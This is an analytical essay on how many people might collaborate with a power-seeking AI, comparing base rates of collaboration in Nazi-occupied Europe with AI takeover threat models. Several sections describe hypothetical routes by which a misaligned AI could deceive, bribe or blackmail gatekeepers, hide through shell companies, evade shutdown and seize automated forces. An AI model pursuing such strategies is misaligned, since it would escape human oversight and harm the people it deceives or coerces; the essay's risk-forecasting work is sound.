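# How Readily Would People Collaborate with a Power-Seeking AI? Evidence from Historical Collaboration

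## What counts as collaboration, and why it matters for AI

Collaboration with an enemy means helping a power hostile to one's own community. The word took on this meaning during the Second World War, when Germany occupied much of Europe, and scholars still disagree about who counts as a collaborator. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked how many people would help an AI system that tried to take control from the people responsible for it, and how much their help would matter.

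An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, hold decisive power over the future. Many accounts of a takeover assume that people would unite against an AI they knew to be hostile, so they don't address whether people would collaborate with it.

Occupied countries used to believe something similar about themselves. For about twenty years after the war, the usual French story was that nearly everyone had backed the resistance and only a few bad people had worked with the Germans. A 1969 documentary and a 1972 history book destroyed that story, according to Digeser's *Collaboration and Its Political Functions* (2021). Ignatieff writes in *The Question of Collaboration* (2023) that most countries under Nazi occupation took two generations to admit that resisters had been the minority, and that people now risk making the opposite mistake of seeing collaboration as normal and resistance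 as something only saints do. A forecast about AI could likewise assume too little collaboration or too much.

### Why an AI might need people

An AI system is misaligned when its aims conflict with those its developers or users intended. It is power-seeking when it tries to gain or keep control over people, money, computers or institutions against the wishes of those responsible for it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the usual reason for thinking that misalignment could lead to power-seeking: more money, computing power and influence will generally help a capable planner achieve its aims, whatever they are. The AI need not hate people to seek power over them. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, with a power-seeking AI, which would be trying to spread and would plan around the people who wanted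 to stop it.

Carlsmith's argument has one step in which AI systems seek power in seriously damaging ways and a separate step in which that effort grows until it disempowers more or less everyone. Human help can affect whether the first leads to the second. Carlsmith lists human labour among the factors that could decide the outcome. An AI might obtain it by paying people (including people willing to break the law), promising them wealth or health, persuading or deceiving them, or blackmailing and threatening them. How much human labour the AI would need depends on how much of the world's machinery is automated.

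People would also be the ones to stop a power-seeking AI. Carlsmith's example of an easy correction is a laboratory that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. That works only if whoever notices is willing to act, so an employee who sides with the AI not only helps it but also leaves one fewer person to stop it.

Carlsmith adds in a footnote that such systems might at some point operate in the open, with some human support or tolerance. He says elsewhere that their main route to power could be largely peaceful, through selling goods and services that people want. This doesn't fit well with the picture of two sides, because the customers would hardly think they had joined one.

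### Three meanings and a blurred edge

The word "collaborate" has more than one meaning, which is why it sounds odd to say that somebody collaborated with a librettist and in a genocide. Digeser, a political scientist, uses a similar sentence to make this point. In the favourable sense, collaboration is a valued partnership, such as that of two co-authors. In the unfavourable sense, it is complicity in somebody else's wrong. In a more neutral sense, it is simply working together.

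The favourable sense of "collaboration" came first, and the French government used it in 1940. That October, Marshal Philippe Pétain, whose regime governed from the town of Vichy after France's defeat, announced on the radio that he was taking the path of collaboration. His government hoped to be recognised as a partner in a new Europe. Digeser finds that newspapers were using the word as an accusation by 1943.

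Calling someone a collaborator in the accusing sense condemns them, so any count of collaborators depends on what the person counting thinks of the cause. The same problem would arise with AI, since somebody who believed that rule by AI would be an improvement would call its helpers partners. For a forecast, it is better to define collaboration by its effect, as action that materially helps a hostile power, whatever the helper's motive. An engineer who smuggles an AI's files out of a data centre helps it just as much if it is blackmailing him as if he believes in it. This definition is close to the neutral sense, which Digeser warns invites confusion because readers still hear the accusation, but that risk seems worth taking.

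Historians usually define collaboration more narrowly. Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944*, observes that no occupation works without cooperation, and reserves the word "collaboration" for cooperation that people at least partly chose and that went beyond what survival required. That restriction makes sense for assigning responsibility, which was the aim of the post-war courts, but a forecast has to include forced cooperation as well.

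Even with a settled definition, no clear line marks the point at which an innocent contribution becomes collaboration. Digeser calls this the threshold problem. Informing on friends or taking direct orders from the perpetrators clearly counts as collaboration. It is less clear whether saluting does, or accepting a job, reporting an ordinary crime to a police force that now answers to the occupier, or negotiating with the occupier for more rations. More facts don't settle such cases, and the parties have reasons to draw the line in different places. An occupier will insist that a given act of cooperation is innocent, while resisters may come to treat everything short of resistance as treachery. Without a clear line, people can also move into collaboration gradually, because if the last step wasn't collaboration, the next one, which is only slightly worse, may not seem to be either.

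Scholars have tried to remove the problem by narrowing the term. John Hickman confined it to citizens of a conquered state who voluntarily take public office under the occupier. His definition is easy to apply, but it leaves out every company that supplied the enemy. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin instead proposed a moral test that defines collaborators as "plan takers", people who adjust their actions to someone else's plan. Digeser applies this test to occupied France. It would exclude most of the Frenchwomen whom crowds punished after the war for relationships with German soldiers, since they were carrying out nobody's plan. It would probably include the officials who took German orders and kept the water and electricity running in Paris.

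An estimate of how many people would collaborate with an AI is likewise nearly meaningless unless it states what counts as collaboration. If collaboration includes selling electricity to a company whose AI has escaped its control unnoticed, or continuing to pay for the company's product, most of the population could count as collaborators. If it includes only deliberate sabotage on the AI's behalf, the share might be tiny.

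### Necessity, conviction and getting by

In 1968, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann distinguished state collaboration from collaborationism, and historians of the period still commonly use the distinction. In Lemmes's account, state collaboration was a strategic choice by the Vichy government, which expected Germany to win and chose what it saw as the lesser evil. Collaborationists helped out of conviction because they identified with Germany's cause. Hoffmann also separated voluntary collaborators from involuntary ones, who acted from a "reluctant recognition of necessity", a phrase quoted in an extract on History News Network. He thought such categories had limited use, because it seemed to him that there were almost as many collaborationisms as people practising them.

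The evidence from France supports his caution. Vichy's leaders said they collaborated out of necessity, but they also used the defeat to get rid of a republic they disliked, and they shared the occupier's anticommunism and antisemitism. The enthusiasts in Paris were also thinking of their careers and, like the ministers, betting on a German victory. The Swiss historian Philippe Burrin, whom Lemmes follows here, concluded that the two groups differed only in degree. The distinction is still useful because it bears on what might change a helper's mind. But people who help an AI are unlikely to divide neatly into the reluctant and the convinced, and what they say about their own motives will be poor evidence of which they are.

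Burrin also thought it wrong to speak of collaboration where ordinary people's "sole preoccupation" was to get through the occupation. He preferred words such as "adaptation" and "accommodation" for what they did. They had a confused picture of the occupier and no idea how things would turn out, they disagreed about where the national interest lay, and they had to find food. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *France Under the Germans*, his book on the period, most French citizens accommodated the occupier, which was expedient and sometimes profitable.

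The word "profitable" shows where the category becomes unclear. Accommodation was somewhat useful to the occupier even when nobody made money from it. Lemmes notes that one of Germany's main aims in France was to keep order with as few of its own personnel as possible. That is much easier when people avoid trouble. Any count should therefore treat accommodation separately, because it would dominate the figures if included as collaboration, but omitting it would hide one of the conditions under which a small hostile force can hold a large population.

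### A working scale

These distinctions give five positions that a person can take towards a hostile power. The examples are imagined.

| Position | What it means | How it might look with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the aims | Helping because one wants the hostile power to win | A researcher who thinks AI should govern gives the system access it shouldn't have |
| Serving for gain or under pressure | Helping knowingly, for money, advancement or safety | A contractor houses its computers for a high fee and keeps quiet |
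| Helping unwittingly | Doing useful work without knowing whom it serves | A freelancer assembles equipment for what looks like an ordinary start-up |
| Accommodating | Adapting in order to get by, without working for its aims | An office worker goes on using the system because the job requires it |
| Resisting | Obstructing or exposing it | A technician reports the system and cuts its power |

The order runs roughly from most to least willing. It does not rank people by usefulness, and a freelancer with the right skills could be more useful to an AI than many admirers. People can also move within the order. The historian Werner Rings wrote of "tactical collaboration", which, as Digeser discusses it, covers administrators who worked with and against the occupier at the same time.

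Unwitting help differs from the two positions above it because it is defined by what the helper knows rather than by motive. The comparison with occupation is also weakest here. People in occupied Paris could see whose army was in the street, but Carlsmith suggests that an AI might work through a shell company or impersonate a human being. Its helpers would then not be choosing whether to side with it.

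People do give this kind of help to other people. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, give the example of Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering organisation created by the packaging industry and its associates. Its campaigns shifted the blame for waste from packaging makers to people who littered, and many of its supporters meant well.

Collaborators can also differ in how much they know. Someone can know that they are working for an AI but not that its developers have lost control of it, or know both but not believe that the AI intends harm. The assumption that people would unite against a hostile AI applies only to those who believe all three.

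### How the question reached AI

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, uses the conquests of the early sixteenth century to study AI takeover. It challenges a simple model in which an AI starts out in a laboratory with almost nothing, and so would need god-like technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* instead describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process" of convincing people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. If that is right, an AI's strength at the start matters less than its ability to recruit. The conflict could even look like one group of people fighting another that has better advisers, rather than people fighting machines, with the AI advisers holding the power at the end.

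Kokotajlo acknowledged that he is not a historian, and a commenter on the talk objected that the peoples who fought beside Cortés were not a single group and had enemies of their own. The objection bears on what counts as collaboration, because these peoples could not have betrayed a common side they didn't belong to. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether "humanity" would be a side that people felt bound to even when loyalty required sacrifice.

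Park and Tegmark, who built a mathematical model of disunity in the face of a shared threat, brought the word into the discussion. They call a person "collaborationist" who believes that they will personally benefit if the adversary takes over. This is broader than Hoffmann's usage because it includes opportunists as well as believers. Their adversary is also a movement of people and companies that wants AI to replace human workers without restriction, rather than an AI acting for itself. Still, some of the statements they collected from well-known figures in AI are relevant to both kinds of adversary. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, for example, has said that people should not resist succession by AI. Holding that opinion is not collaboration, since it gives no material help to a hostile system, but such a conviction could lead someone to help willingly.

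Online discussion has since divided willing helpers further, into those who would agree with the AI's goal and those who might care little about the goal but help because they were attached to the AI itself, as a friend or companion of many years. This distinction is conjecture so far, but it could matter in practice because proof that the AI's aims were terrible might win back someone who had agreed with them on mistaken grounds, yet have no effect on someone who loved the AI.

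Asking whether people would help a power-seeking AI is too vague to be useful, because among eight billion people somebody surely would, and it might make no difference. A useful answer has to specify who would help, what they would contribute, and what they would know about the system. Who helps matters because a handful of gatekeepers, people whose positions give them access to something few others can reach, such as a weapon or a data centre, could outweigh millions of sympathisers. Contributions could range from years of skilled work to a single signature. The answer also depends on how close the AI seems to winning. French collaboration rested on the expectation that Germany would win, and the middle and upper classes largely withdrew from the collaborationist movements in 1943 and 1944, as a German victory came to look unlikely. An AI still in hiding would have to rely mostly on people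 who didn't know what it was, while one that looked certain to win could recruit openly, even among people who would have refused to help a year earlier.

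## What human help a power-seeking AI would need

An AI that needed a thousand helpers would have to find one person in eight million, while one that needed twenty million would have to find one in four hundred. Without an estimate of how many helpers the AI would need, nobody can tell whether the rates of collaboration seen in past wars would be enough. That number depends partly on what the AI is trying to do.

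Causing human extinction would require more of an AI than other kinds of takeover. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND research institute, was on a team that tried to describe how an AI could do it. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, he lists four requirements. The AI would need extinction as its aim, control of the physical systems that could cause it, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. A takeover that leaves people alive does not require the last of these. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Bales, likewise distinguishes several senses in which humanity could lose power and concludes that the most radical would require an extremely powerful AI.

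A power-seeking AI might benefit from four kinds of human help: access from a few gatekeepers, cover from political or business leaders, inaction from the public, and physical work from a large workforce.

### A few people in the right places

On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes a takeover that could start with a handful of allies. He assumes a very large number of AI systems, each about as capable as a skilled person. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies could earn money through research and trading, and spend it on computers to run more copies.

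This plan is vulnerable because people could switch the computers off. The AIs would therefore need property where their computers were safe from shutdown, and Karnofsky suggests that human allies could hold it for them. The AIs could recruit these allies by deceiving or threatening people, or by sincerely telling them that the AIs would probably end up in charge and promising to treat their helpers better. Since people would officially own the property, the authorities might not recognise the danger.

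Such a plan needs few people, and most of them are replaceable. If one landlord refuses, the AI can try another, so refusing does little good unless almost everyone refuses or the person who refuses also reports the approach. A single refusal could end the attempt if it comes from a gatekeeper who controls something with no substitute, such as a weapon. But the AI might still get in by hacking, and Karnofsky thinks AIs could also use a company's own computers as their base while appearing to work for the company. Refusal by every gatekeeper would therefore slow such an AI but might not stop it.

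### Leaders and the public

An AI could also rule through leaders who stay in their positions. Karnofsky mentions that it might threaten political leaders and chief executives, or make a deal with a government. An AI protected by a government would have less need to hide, and other states might hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries. If leaders refused to cooperate, the police, courts and army could still act against the AI once they found out about it, so it would have to stay hidden or win by force.

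A leader who provides cover for an AI may think he is using it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is mainly about people who seize power with AI systems that obey them. It also considers plotters who don't realise that their AI is misaligned. Their coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power from them. An obviously misaligned AI would attract fewer plotters, so this route to power depends on the AI seeming loyal.

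Takeovers that work through existing institutions, especially coups, depend on most people not resisting. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. If the public refused to cooperate, people could strike, ignore orders or cut off supplies, and the AI would have to coerce or replace them.

One reader of Karnofsky's post objected that warning signs of an AI takeover should lead people to unite, because a takeover would be bad for virtually everyone, whereas civil wars divide people with competing interests. The same reader didn't think this a strong objection, given humanity's record on global problems. The objection also depends on people understanding the warning signs. In Karnofsky's account, they might see that some AIs were gathering resources and behaving unethically, yet remain unsure how large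 the threat was.

### The workforce

Physical work is the hardest help for an AI to do without. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, points out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that if people stopped working in any major sector of the economy, that sector's output would fall to nothing. Tractors multiply what farmers can grow, but without farmers they would sit idle. Cotra calls the point at which machines can barely keep a sector going without people "adequacy". AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants as well as software, hasn't reached it.

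An earlier post in Planned Obsolescence, from January 2026, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one in which the AI systems and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. A misaligned AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would destroy itself too. Cotra adds that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. The workforce matters most in that scenario, because a lasting refusal to work would eventually shut the AI down.

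Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. They work for wages in places such as mines, power stations and chip factories, and have no reason to think they are helping a hostile power. An AI that took control quietly could keep them working without recruiting them, by making sure that somebody kept paying them. It could hire people openly for extra tasks, since AI agents can already do this through an online marketplace. To withdraw their work, millions would have to learn what had happened, believe it and give up their pay. They would also be shutting down power stations and mines that everyone else relies on.

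### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will keep needing so many people. Lee is a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and other robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

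Part of the disagreement is about robot hands. Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are far worse than people at handling objects. The human hand has many touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it takes precise force. Cotra suspects that the robots are limited mainly by their AI rather than their bodies, in which case better AI would make existing bodies useful.

Binder (2026) supports her in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* with the example of amputees who farm and weld using a split hook, two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Factories could also mount tools directly on robot arms. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Poor robot hands therefore seem a weaker reason for his long forecast than the unreliability of the whole robot.

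Lee says a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. He also remembers small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus six years earlier and seemed about to spread everywhere, but still haven't. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years before there are hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired ones.

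Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate from robot production if it were clearly doubling every year. Lee said that manufacturing costs follow predictable curves, but nobody can predict when a robot will become reliable enough. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, and the remaining fraction took far longer than people expected.

Production of humanoid robots is growing. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report an industry count of more than 40,000 for the same months in China alone. If production doubled every year from either level, it would pass ten million robots a year after seven or eight years, within Cotra's decade. But Lee's argument depends on how long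 the robots last, which shipment figures don't show.

The two also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but manuals leave out. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. If Lee is right, some of these technicians would be gatekeepers, because an AI wouldn't know how to direct unskilled workers to replace them.

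Cotra then asked about an easier milestone, an AI population that a thousand people could sustain. These people would wear cameras and earpieces and do unskilled physical work under the AI's direction. She also imagined millions of robots, with people filling the remaining gaps, much as they do in highly automated factories today.

Lee agreed that an AI could direct a human workforce in this way a decade or more before it could do without one, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. But he thought the AI would need more like tens of millions of people, because the tasks left for humans are scattered around the world. Even if a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine for the other 1%. The same goes for climbing telephone poles and pulling cable through crawl spaces. He wasn't sure, and later said it might be millions or hundreds of millions.

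He also doubted that there would be a long period in which a thousand people were enough. If the AI needed only a thousand workers, it could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. On this view, the need for people would stay very high until late and then disappear quickly.

Binder thinks the tasks that still need people would hold back an automated economy much less than Lee supposes. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could do the one that remained. But this argument is about growth, and it assumes the workers are willing. If they refused to do the remaining task, automating the other nineteen might be of little use. Binder also expects the first years of a robot boom to draw more people into factories, so an AI's need for human labour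 could rise before it fell.

An AI might be able to become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks very advanced AI might design tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, with people and robots doing the laboratory work. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. If it worked sooner, the AI might never need a large workforce of its own, and it would need help from laboratory workers far more than from miners.

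### Replacing the people who could refuse

Even a dictator has always depended on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Their reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on power. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check, because a leader could replace all of these people with systems loyal only to him. Strikes would be ineffective if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and after a coup the new ruler could replace even his own supporters.

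Forethought's argument depends on AI much more capable than any available in April 2025, when its report appeared. Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious about autonomous weapons, but thinks competition between countries or a crisis could lead them to deploy these weapons hastily. Partial automation might be enough for a coup, since some coups have needed only a few battalions. Binder sees a similar danger in civilian life. Governments have had to answer to citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and full automation could make every state resemble one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people.

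Both describe human rulers, but a misaligned AI would benefit from the same changes. If it gained control of an automated army, by deceiving its commanders or by hacking, it wouldn't have to persuade any soldiers to fire. An army might automate for ordinary military reasons long before any AI tried to take power, which would reduce the number of collaborators an AI would need. At least at first, the decision would still belong to people, but it would rest with the officials who choose which systems to install and who can override them, rather than with thousands of soldiers.

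### How long refusal would matter

If an AI able to seize power appeared in 2030, it might need human workers for only about six more years on Cotra's forecast. On Lee's median forecast, it would need them into the 2070s. People could defeat the AI by generally refusing to work for as long as it needed them, and the two forecasts differ by about forty years on how long that would be.

The power could weaken well before the end, though. An AI that needs a million workers needs cooperation on the scale of a large industry. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors become a serious concern. She wants someone to map all of AI production, count the people it needs and track how that number changes. Nobody in the debate could point to such a count.

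*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues formally that people lose bargaining power as an AI needs them less. It considers an AI that doesn't care about people and deals with them only because their cooperation is useful. The AI will give them no larger a share of the resources than their cooperation contributes to its output. If they contribute a tenth of the output, they can get at most a tenth of the resources, and this limit falls to zero as the AI stops depending on them. Competition for their work can raise their share only up to the limit. Even if people could still add something to production, they might receive less for it than they had before AI.

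An AI that doesn't care about its collaborators has a reason to keep its promises to them only while it needs their help, and they would remove that reason by helping it become self-sufficient.

An AI system's dependence on people doesn't guarantee that it will behave well either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans and AI systems as two populations that affect each other's growth. AI systems that rely entirely on human upkeep can't outlast the people who provide it, whereas sufficiently autonomous ones can keep multiplying as humans decline. But in the model, dependence favours aligned systems only because people reward aligned behaviour, which helps those systems multiply. If workers maintained every system regardless of its behaviour, they would give up this influence even while the systems still needed them.

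## How many people collaborated under occupation

German-occupied Europe has the best-documented base rates for collaboration. A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases, and it serves as a starting point for an estimate. After the war, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and France each punished between about 0.3% and about 1.6% of their population for helping Germany. Many more people had done useful work for the Germans but were never tried.

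Even 0.3% of people now alive would be about 24 million, which is the scale of workforce Cotra thinks today's AI systems need.

### Investigated, punished and imprisoned

*Collaboration with the Third Reich*, an essay in the Jewish Political Studies Review, compares how many people the five countries punished. The table lists the essay's figures alongside other counts. All figures are shares of the whole population, including children, and a dash marks a missing figure.

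| Country | Fascist party members | Volunteers for German forces | Investigated | Punished | Sentenced to prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | – | several thousand people | 3.2% | 1.4 to 1.6% | 0.63% |
| Denmark | – | – | – | about 0.3% | 0.37% |
| Netherlands | – | about 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.6 to 1.2% | 0.42% |
| Belgium | – | – | – | nearly 1% | 0.60% |
| France | at least 0.07% | – | 0.24% listed as suspects | about 0.3% | 0.09% |

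The figures for parties and volunteers are the weakest. The French figure covers only the two largest fascist parties on a 1945 intelligence list. The Dutch figure is based on a comparison with Britain. *Collaboration with the Third Reich* says that if Britons had joined the Waffen-SS, the SS's fighting force, at the Dutch rate, about 200,000 would have enlisted. Britain had about 48 million people, so the rate was roughly 0.4%. The Netherlands supplied more men for its size than any other occupied country in Western Europe. Fewer than half of the Dutch volunteers joined for ideological reasons, so many weren't convinced Nazis. The essay puts average support for the most committed collaborators, those who fully shared Germany's aims, at under 2% of the population.

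The table has no column for resisters because definitions of resistance vary too much. Historians have used the word for armed attacks, strikes, illegal newspapers and almost anything else that hindered the enemy. Some people would also count as both collaborators and resisters. Frenchmen who worked for the Germans during the week might attend the funeral of a British airman or listen to the BBC at night.

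People easily confuse one stage of the legal process with another when citing figures for Norway. The authorities investigated 92,805 Norwegians, or 3.2% of the population. Courts sentenced about 46,000 of them (1.6% of the population) for collaboration, and about 18,000 received prison terms. Digeser, citing the historian István Deák, writes that Norway tried nearly 4% of its population and imprisoned 17,000 people. The prison figure is about right, but the figure of nearly 4% is too high even for investigations and more than double the share sentenced.

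The two Danish figures can't both be right if they cover the same kind of punishment, since a country can't imprison more people than it punishes. Rounding might explain part of the difference. The punishment figures are probably good enough to show that Norway punished several times as large a share of its people as Denmark did, but small differences between countries are unreliable.

Deák also estimates that European courts investigated one in every twenty adult men. Another common estimate is that the trials affected 2 or 3% of Europeans. Adult men were roughly a third of the population, so Deák's figure amounts to about 1.6% of all Europeans, and adding the women whom the courts investigated would bring it closer to the other estimate.

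### One country counted in different ways

The Dutch records allow a comparison within a single country. Most of the numbers below come from the historian Ido de Haan's *Failures and mistakes*, which puts the Dutch population at about ten million.

| What is counted | People | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions for specific crimes of collaboration | 14,562 | 0.15% |
| All convictions, including those by lay tribunals | 64,482 | 0.6% |
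| Arrests | 120,000 to 150,000 | 1.2 to 1.5% |
| Investigations | 165,000 | 1.7% |
| Personal files | about 400,000 | 4% |
| Members of the Nederlandse Unie | 700,000 to 800,000 | 7 to 8% |

The smallest group includes informers, who did some of the worst things and could do enormous harm even in small numbers. Only 1,342 of the convictions, or about one for every 7,500 Dutch people, were for betraying others to the Germans, often Jews in hiding. Some informers must have escaped conviction.

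The lay tribunals judged people who had committed no specific crime but had failed to show loyal citizenship, such as members of the Dutch Nazi party and war profiteers. Any citizen could file a complaint against any other, so the number of convictions depended partly on how many people were willing to do so.

De Haan also writes that over 100,000 people were convicted and imprisoned, which doesn't match the 64,482 convictions. The larger number may include people who were detained but never convicted. Counting them could also explain why *Collaboration with the Third Reich* reports that the Netherlands punished 1.2% of its population, since that would be about 120,000 people, close to the number of arrests.

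It is debatable whether the Nederlandse Unie, in the last row of the table, counts as collaboration. It was a mass movement that began in the summer of 1940. Its leaders wanted to unify the country and keep the Dutch Nazi party from taking over, and they accepted that this meant adapting to the occupation. *Collaboration with the Third Reich* calls it the most successful movement of conditional collaborators in Europe, meaning people who supported part of the Nazi programme. An official Dutch inquiry in 1945 found that the movement had made mistakes but had generally stood firm, and one of its leaders later became prime minister. Counting the movement as collaboration could raise the share of Dutch people who chose some form of political collaboration by seven or eight percentage points.

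The shares are much higher among people in official posts. The authorities purged about 10% of the country's 380,000 civil servants. They looked even more closely at the burgomasters, the mayors who ran all local affairs after the city councils were abolished in March 1941. Of the 1,054 burgomasters in office when the occupation began, 726 stayed until the end. The purge boards discharged 131 of these, reprimanded 110 and pushed nine into resigning. They decided that another 95 had "made mistakes" but took no action against them. Some of the burgomasters who escaped punishment had helped to arrest Jews.

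In total, the boards faulted 345 burgomasters, or 48% of those who stayed. Even if everyone who left early had behaved perfectly, that would be a third of the original group. The boards were fairly lenient, since no burgomaster had officially protested when the councils were disbanded.

The Germans needed something from every mayor, while a farmer or a schoolteacher might go through the whole war without being asked for anything important. The share of the population that collaborated doesn't separate people who refused to help from people who were never asked. The mayors' record is therefore probably a better starting point for forecasting how gatekeepers would respond if an AI deliberately approached them than the 0.6% of Dutch people with convictions. It's still imperfect, because the mayors were answering an occupier that already controlled the country.

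### Help that the courts missed

Deák found that nearly every court in post-war Europe arrived at its own definition of collaboration. Norway made it a crime to belong to the country's fascist party, Nasjonal Samling, and prosecuted passive members along with active ones. The Norwegian total therefore depends heavily on the size of the party. Norway imprisoned nearly seven times as large a share of its people as France did, but this ratio does not measure how willing each population was to collaborate, because millions of people in France obeyed a collaborating government without joining anything.

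A low number of trials doesn't necessarily mean that few people collaborated. After 35 years of Japanese rule, South Korean authorities referred 38 cases to court, according to Digeser. In a country of some twenty million people, that is about one case for every half a million. This rate mostly reflects how willing the new state was to prosecute people who had worked for Japan.

Court figures leave out suspects who were killed before they could be tried. Digeser mentions 10,000 summary executions in France. If everyone executed was a collaborator, they would add about 25 people per 100,000 to the French total, more than a quarter of the number who received prison sentences.

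The largest omission is economic help. G. E. Langemeijer, a Dutch legal expert, concluded in 1952 that the trials were meant to punish people who had publicly abandoned the national cause. Profiting from the occupation mattered less. An ordinary person who had joined a Nazi party was therefore at greater risk of punishment than a businessman who had made a fortune from German contracts. Administrative help also tended to go unpunished. Norwegian police officers had taken part in the deportation of Jews, and Norwegian guards had served in camps where thousands of prisoners of war died, but Norway's trials concentrated on treason against the state.

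In 1943, Germany took half of France's non-agricultural output and an even larger share of its farm produce. Most of the workers who produced and transported goods would have contributed to both German and French supplies, so the share of output Germany took is not the share of workers who helped it. Under the broad definition, which counts any material help, most of the working population probably collaborated.

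Farmers, builders, clerks and factory workers of this kind belong to what Werner Rings called neutral collaborators, people who adapted because they had to live. Deák considered them the vast majority of Europeans. Nearly all of them fit the category of accommodation, but they still supplied the occupier. A count that leaves them out measures how many people took Germany's side, but it is a poor measure of how much help Germany received.

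The courts also erred in the other direction, by punishing people who had given Germany little material help. A passive party member might have only paid a subscription. Courts in several countries punished women for relationships with German soldiers, in some cases with up to five years in prison. These people are counted in the totals, while the owner of a factory that supplied the German army may not be.

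A country's collaboration rate can correctly be put at 2% or at well over half, depending on the definition. The lower figure is roughly the share of people the authorities thought worth investigating, and the higher one is the share whose work the occupier could use. Neither figure measures how many people wanted Germany to win. Both cover several years, so they include people who helped early and stopped, or who helped only once.

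### How many Germans it took

Another measure of local help is how few of its own people the occupier needed. According to the historian Tony Judt's *Postwar* (2005), about 1,500 Germans administered France, supported by 6,000 German police. France had some forty million people, or about 5,300 for every German official or policeman. Judt observes that a skeleton staff was enough in the Netherlands too.

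Norway seems to have been completely different. Fritsche's *Negotiating spaces under German occupation* puts the number of German soldiers there at around 350,000 among three million Norwegians, or one for every eight or nine inhabitants. This was the largest German presence in any occupied country relative to its population. Soldiers filled the cinemas, trams and park benches.

But the French figure counts administrators and police, while the Norwegian figure counts troops. Germany had just over 50,000 military personnel in Norway in April 1940, or about one for every sixty inhabitants. The total of about 350,000 dates from May 1945, after large forces had retreated into Norway from Finland, so the ratio based on it reflects where the German army ended up more than how many men it took to control Norwegians.

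The French ratio is better evidence of local cooperation, because 1,500 people can't run the schools, railways, tax offices and courts of a country that size. French officials did that work. But the 7,500 Germans who held France were backed by an army that everybody knew had just defeated the French one. An AI that wanted to govern through a few loyal overseers would also need some threat or benefit that made it worthwhile for everyone else to obey.

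### Why some French towns had more collaborators

National averages conceal large differences between places. The best evidence on what caused some of those differences comes from *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2023), a study of France. It examines whether people were more likely to collaborate if they came from a town whose soldiers had served under Pétain, the Vichy leader. He had been a national hero since 1916, when he commanded the French forces at the battle of Verdun.

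Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues used a list of collaborators that French army intelligence compiled in 1944 and 1945 under Colonel Paul Paillole. Its 2,106 pages contain 95,314 entries, about one for every 420 people in France. The list disappeared after the war, turned up at a trial in 1997, vanished again and became public only in 2015. According to the 2020 working-paper version of their study, the list includes 17,968 members of the Rassemblement National Populaire, a fascist party; 15,404 members of the Milice, the militia that hunted Jews and resisters; 9,403 members of another fascist party, the Parti Populaire Français; and 5,274 people who worked for the Gestapo.

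The people on the list were suspects who, according to its introduction, needed thorough investigation. The list is also incomplete. If the rate of 300 per 100,000 is right, French courts punished about 120,000 people, which is more than the list contains. Some names came from lucky captures, such as a file naming every member of the Parti Populaire Français, which Paillole's network seized in a raid in 1943. A group that kept no membership list, or hid it better, would be harder to count. The list names only 1,550 economic collaborators, although France was giving Germany half of its industrial output.

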